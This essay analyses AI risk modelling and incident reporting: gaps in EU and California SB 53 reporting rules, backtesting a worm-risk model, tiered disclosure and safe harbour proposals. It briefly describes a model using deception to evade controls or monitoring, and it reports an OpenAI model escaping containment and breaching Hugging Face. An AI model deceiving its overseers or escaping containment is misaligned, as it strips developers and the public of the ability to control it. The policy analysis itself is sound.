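The reporting rules have gaps. The EU deadlines start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the developer of an open-weight model may never find out. California's SB 53 may not require a report on a worm that a hacker directs from start to finish, because such a worm may not count as a catastrophic risk. The law also leaves out many near misses. If a model escapes its developer's control but hurts nobody, the developer has to report it only if the model used deception to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and show a material increase in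 catastrophic risk.

Researchers who want to revise a scenario may learn little from the incident reports that are filed. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, once a year from 2027. That information could show that incidents are becoming more common without showing which of the scenario's assumptions was wrong.

International channels are less developed. The signatories of the Paris Call included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The United States announced a separate channel with China for AI incidents after a summit in September, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Either government would have to know about an incident before it could warn the other through this channel. California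 may forward its reports to Washington, but SB 53 does not require it to.

### Why incidents are hard to learn from

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that developers may publicise their successes and keep quiet about their failures. A risk model built on such reports could overstate how well safeguards work.

Attributing an incident to AI is difficult even when the incident is public. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software flaws typically do not record AI's contribution, even where other sources confirm it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaw disclosures in October 2026, nicknamed "Black October", as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But a disclosure means only that somebody found a flaw, possibly a defender trying to get it fixed, so more disclosures could lead to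 more attacks or to safer software. Lambert also mentions a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but considers that industry a poor indicator because thieves were stealing from it long before AI could help them.

Inconsistent damage figures make it hard to backtest a model, which means running it on past conditions and comparing its output with what happened. Estimates of the SoBig worm's cost run from $500 million to $65 billion. A model's estimate of $5 billion would be ten times the lowest figure and one-thirteenth of the highest. The $65 billion figure is in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use for their history of worms, but both they and the researcher who compiled the dataset distrust its damage figures.

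Halstead and Righetti estimate a 99% chance that, in a given year, at least one lone hobbyist would release a data-damaging worm if able to. Their history of worms provides a rough test of this estimate. Ability was not much of an obstacle around 2000, since by one estimate the ILOVEYOU worm took one person two weeks to make. If the 99% figure had applied then, such worms should have appeared nearly every year. Their list of major worms includes two that damaged data between 1998 and 2005, both probably the work of lone hackers. That implies a yearly chance of about 22%. Counting the four to nine worms that lone hackers meant to be destructive, whether or not they damaged data, raises it to between 39% and 68%.

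The 99% figure could still be right, because the list includes only worms that someone claimed did more than $800 million of damage, and many more people can write code today. But the result depends heavily on which worms the analyst counts, and nobody decided that before seeing the data.

The last obstacle is finding a baseline without AI, which will get harder with time. Researchers cannot tell from a record of 90 successful attacks in a year whether 30 or 70 of them would have happened without AI. Data from before attackers used AI can serve as a substitute for now, but they become less relevant each year as software and defences change. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually be able to measure AI's effect only by recruiting people to attempt the same tasks with and without it.

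### Testing the parts of a model

Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a model of a catastrophe without comparing it with real outcomes, even though the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes.

Years without a rare event are weak evidence about how likely it is. The median expert in the worm survey gave a 41% chance of a $10 billion attack in a year if the capability were widely available, and the median superforecaster gave 15%. Suppose a reader considers the two figures equally likely to be right and the true chance stays the same from year to year. After one year without such an attack, the reader should be 59% confident in the lower figure. After five such years, that confidence should rise to only 86%, and by then the AI models in the question would be long obsolete.

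Testing one part of a model can be much quicker. Companies already run uplift studies, in which novices attempt a task with AI's help, and Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with the risk model's estimates before adding them to the model. The order matters because a model will naturally fit data already used to build it. In the worm model, a study could test the capability estimate, and software companies could supply better figures on how fast users install patches, but neither would show how many people want to release a worm.

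Analysts can also check whether a model is stable. An error in an input matters less if that input hardly affects the result. If different panels' estimates lead to the same ranking of factors by importance, the model is at least coherent, but it can still be wrong, for example because every panel left out the same route to harm.

Some workshop participants wanted developers to draft each risk model and outsiders to challenge it with independent information. Another concern was that an organisation might sell services to a developer and later audit that developer.

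### How much to publish

Tiered disclosure can let critics check a scenario without giving attackers its details. Jackson and colleagues report support for a system in which the public sees the main findings and trusted technical bodies see the full steps and figures. Access would depend on a recipient's security clearance or legal role.

Participants suggested that a model's structure, meaning which factors it includes and how they connect, may often be more useful to share than the factors' values, which can be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. This does not seem true of every model. Halstead and Righetti published their estimates of how willing each class of attacker is, so readers can see a serious disagreement about criminal teams, with estimates ranging from 4% to 90%. Those numbers are of no practical use to a criminal. A detailed account of how the steps of an attack fit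 together could be more dangerous, even without numbers. It would make more sense to assess each item by how much it would help an attacker and how much it would help a critic.

Companies may also withhold information about a danger they cannot yet remedy, for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. Participants therefore proposed "safe harbour" rules to shield those who disclose in good faith. Such rules would need limits, or a company could use early disclosure to escape responsibility for harm it then failed to prevent.

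Participants also wanted a trusted body, independent of both government and industry, to receive reports. Their example was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators. NASA is part of the government, but it does not regulate airlines. A similar body for AI would have to convince companies that reporting a near miss would not lead directly to a penalty.

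### Waiting for a disaster

A major incident can improve defences. Of the 17 worms on Halstead and Righetti's list, 13 appeared between 1999 and 2004. In 2003 Microsoft began issuing patches on a regular schedule, explicitly in response to worms. That year it also introduced a filter that by 2004 caught more than 90% of unwanted email. In 2004 it changed the default update setting in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date software rose from 5% to 90%. Only four major worms followed, all from organised groups or states.

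Halstead and Righetti also cite a study in which the average effort behind a piece of malware rose from about one person-month to ten between 2000 and 2018. That fits their view that better security made attacks harder, though it could also mean that attackers had become more ambitious. The evidence as a whole suggests that worms did decline and that Microsoft's changes probably contributed.

But the improvement took several years and many attacks. A single warning may achieve little in the short term. NotPetya struck within weeks of WannaCry, used exploits from the same leak, and did roughly ten times as much damage, even though a patch was available.

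People could learn from the early worms because the damage was limited and they could rebuild. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, and after a permanent loss of control, people could not act on what they learned. Some decisions also can't be reversed, even when people can recover from the harm. If a worm attack convinced a developer that it should never have published a model's weights, copies would still be in circulation.

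When a scenario ends in irreversible harm, the useful evidence has to come from its early steps. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model broke containment and breached Hugging Face, and there was time to respond. On a plain reading of SB 53, a developer might not have to report a similar escape to California.
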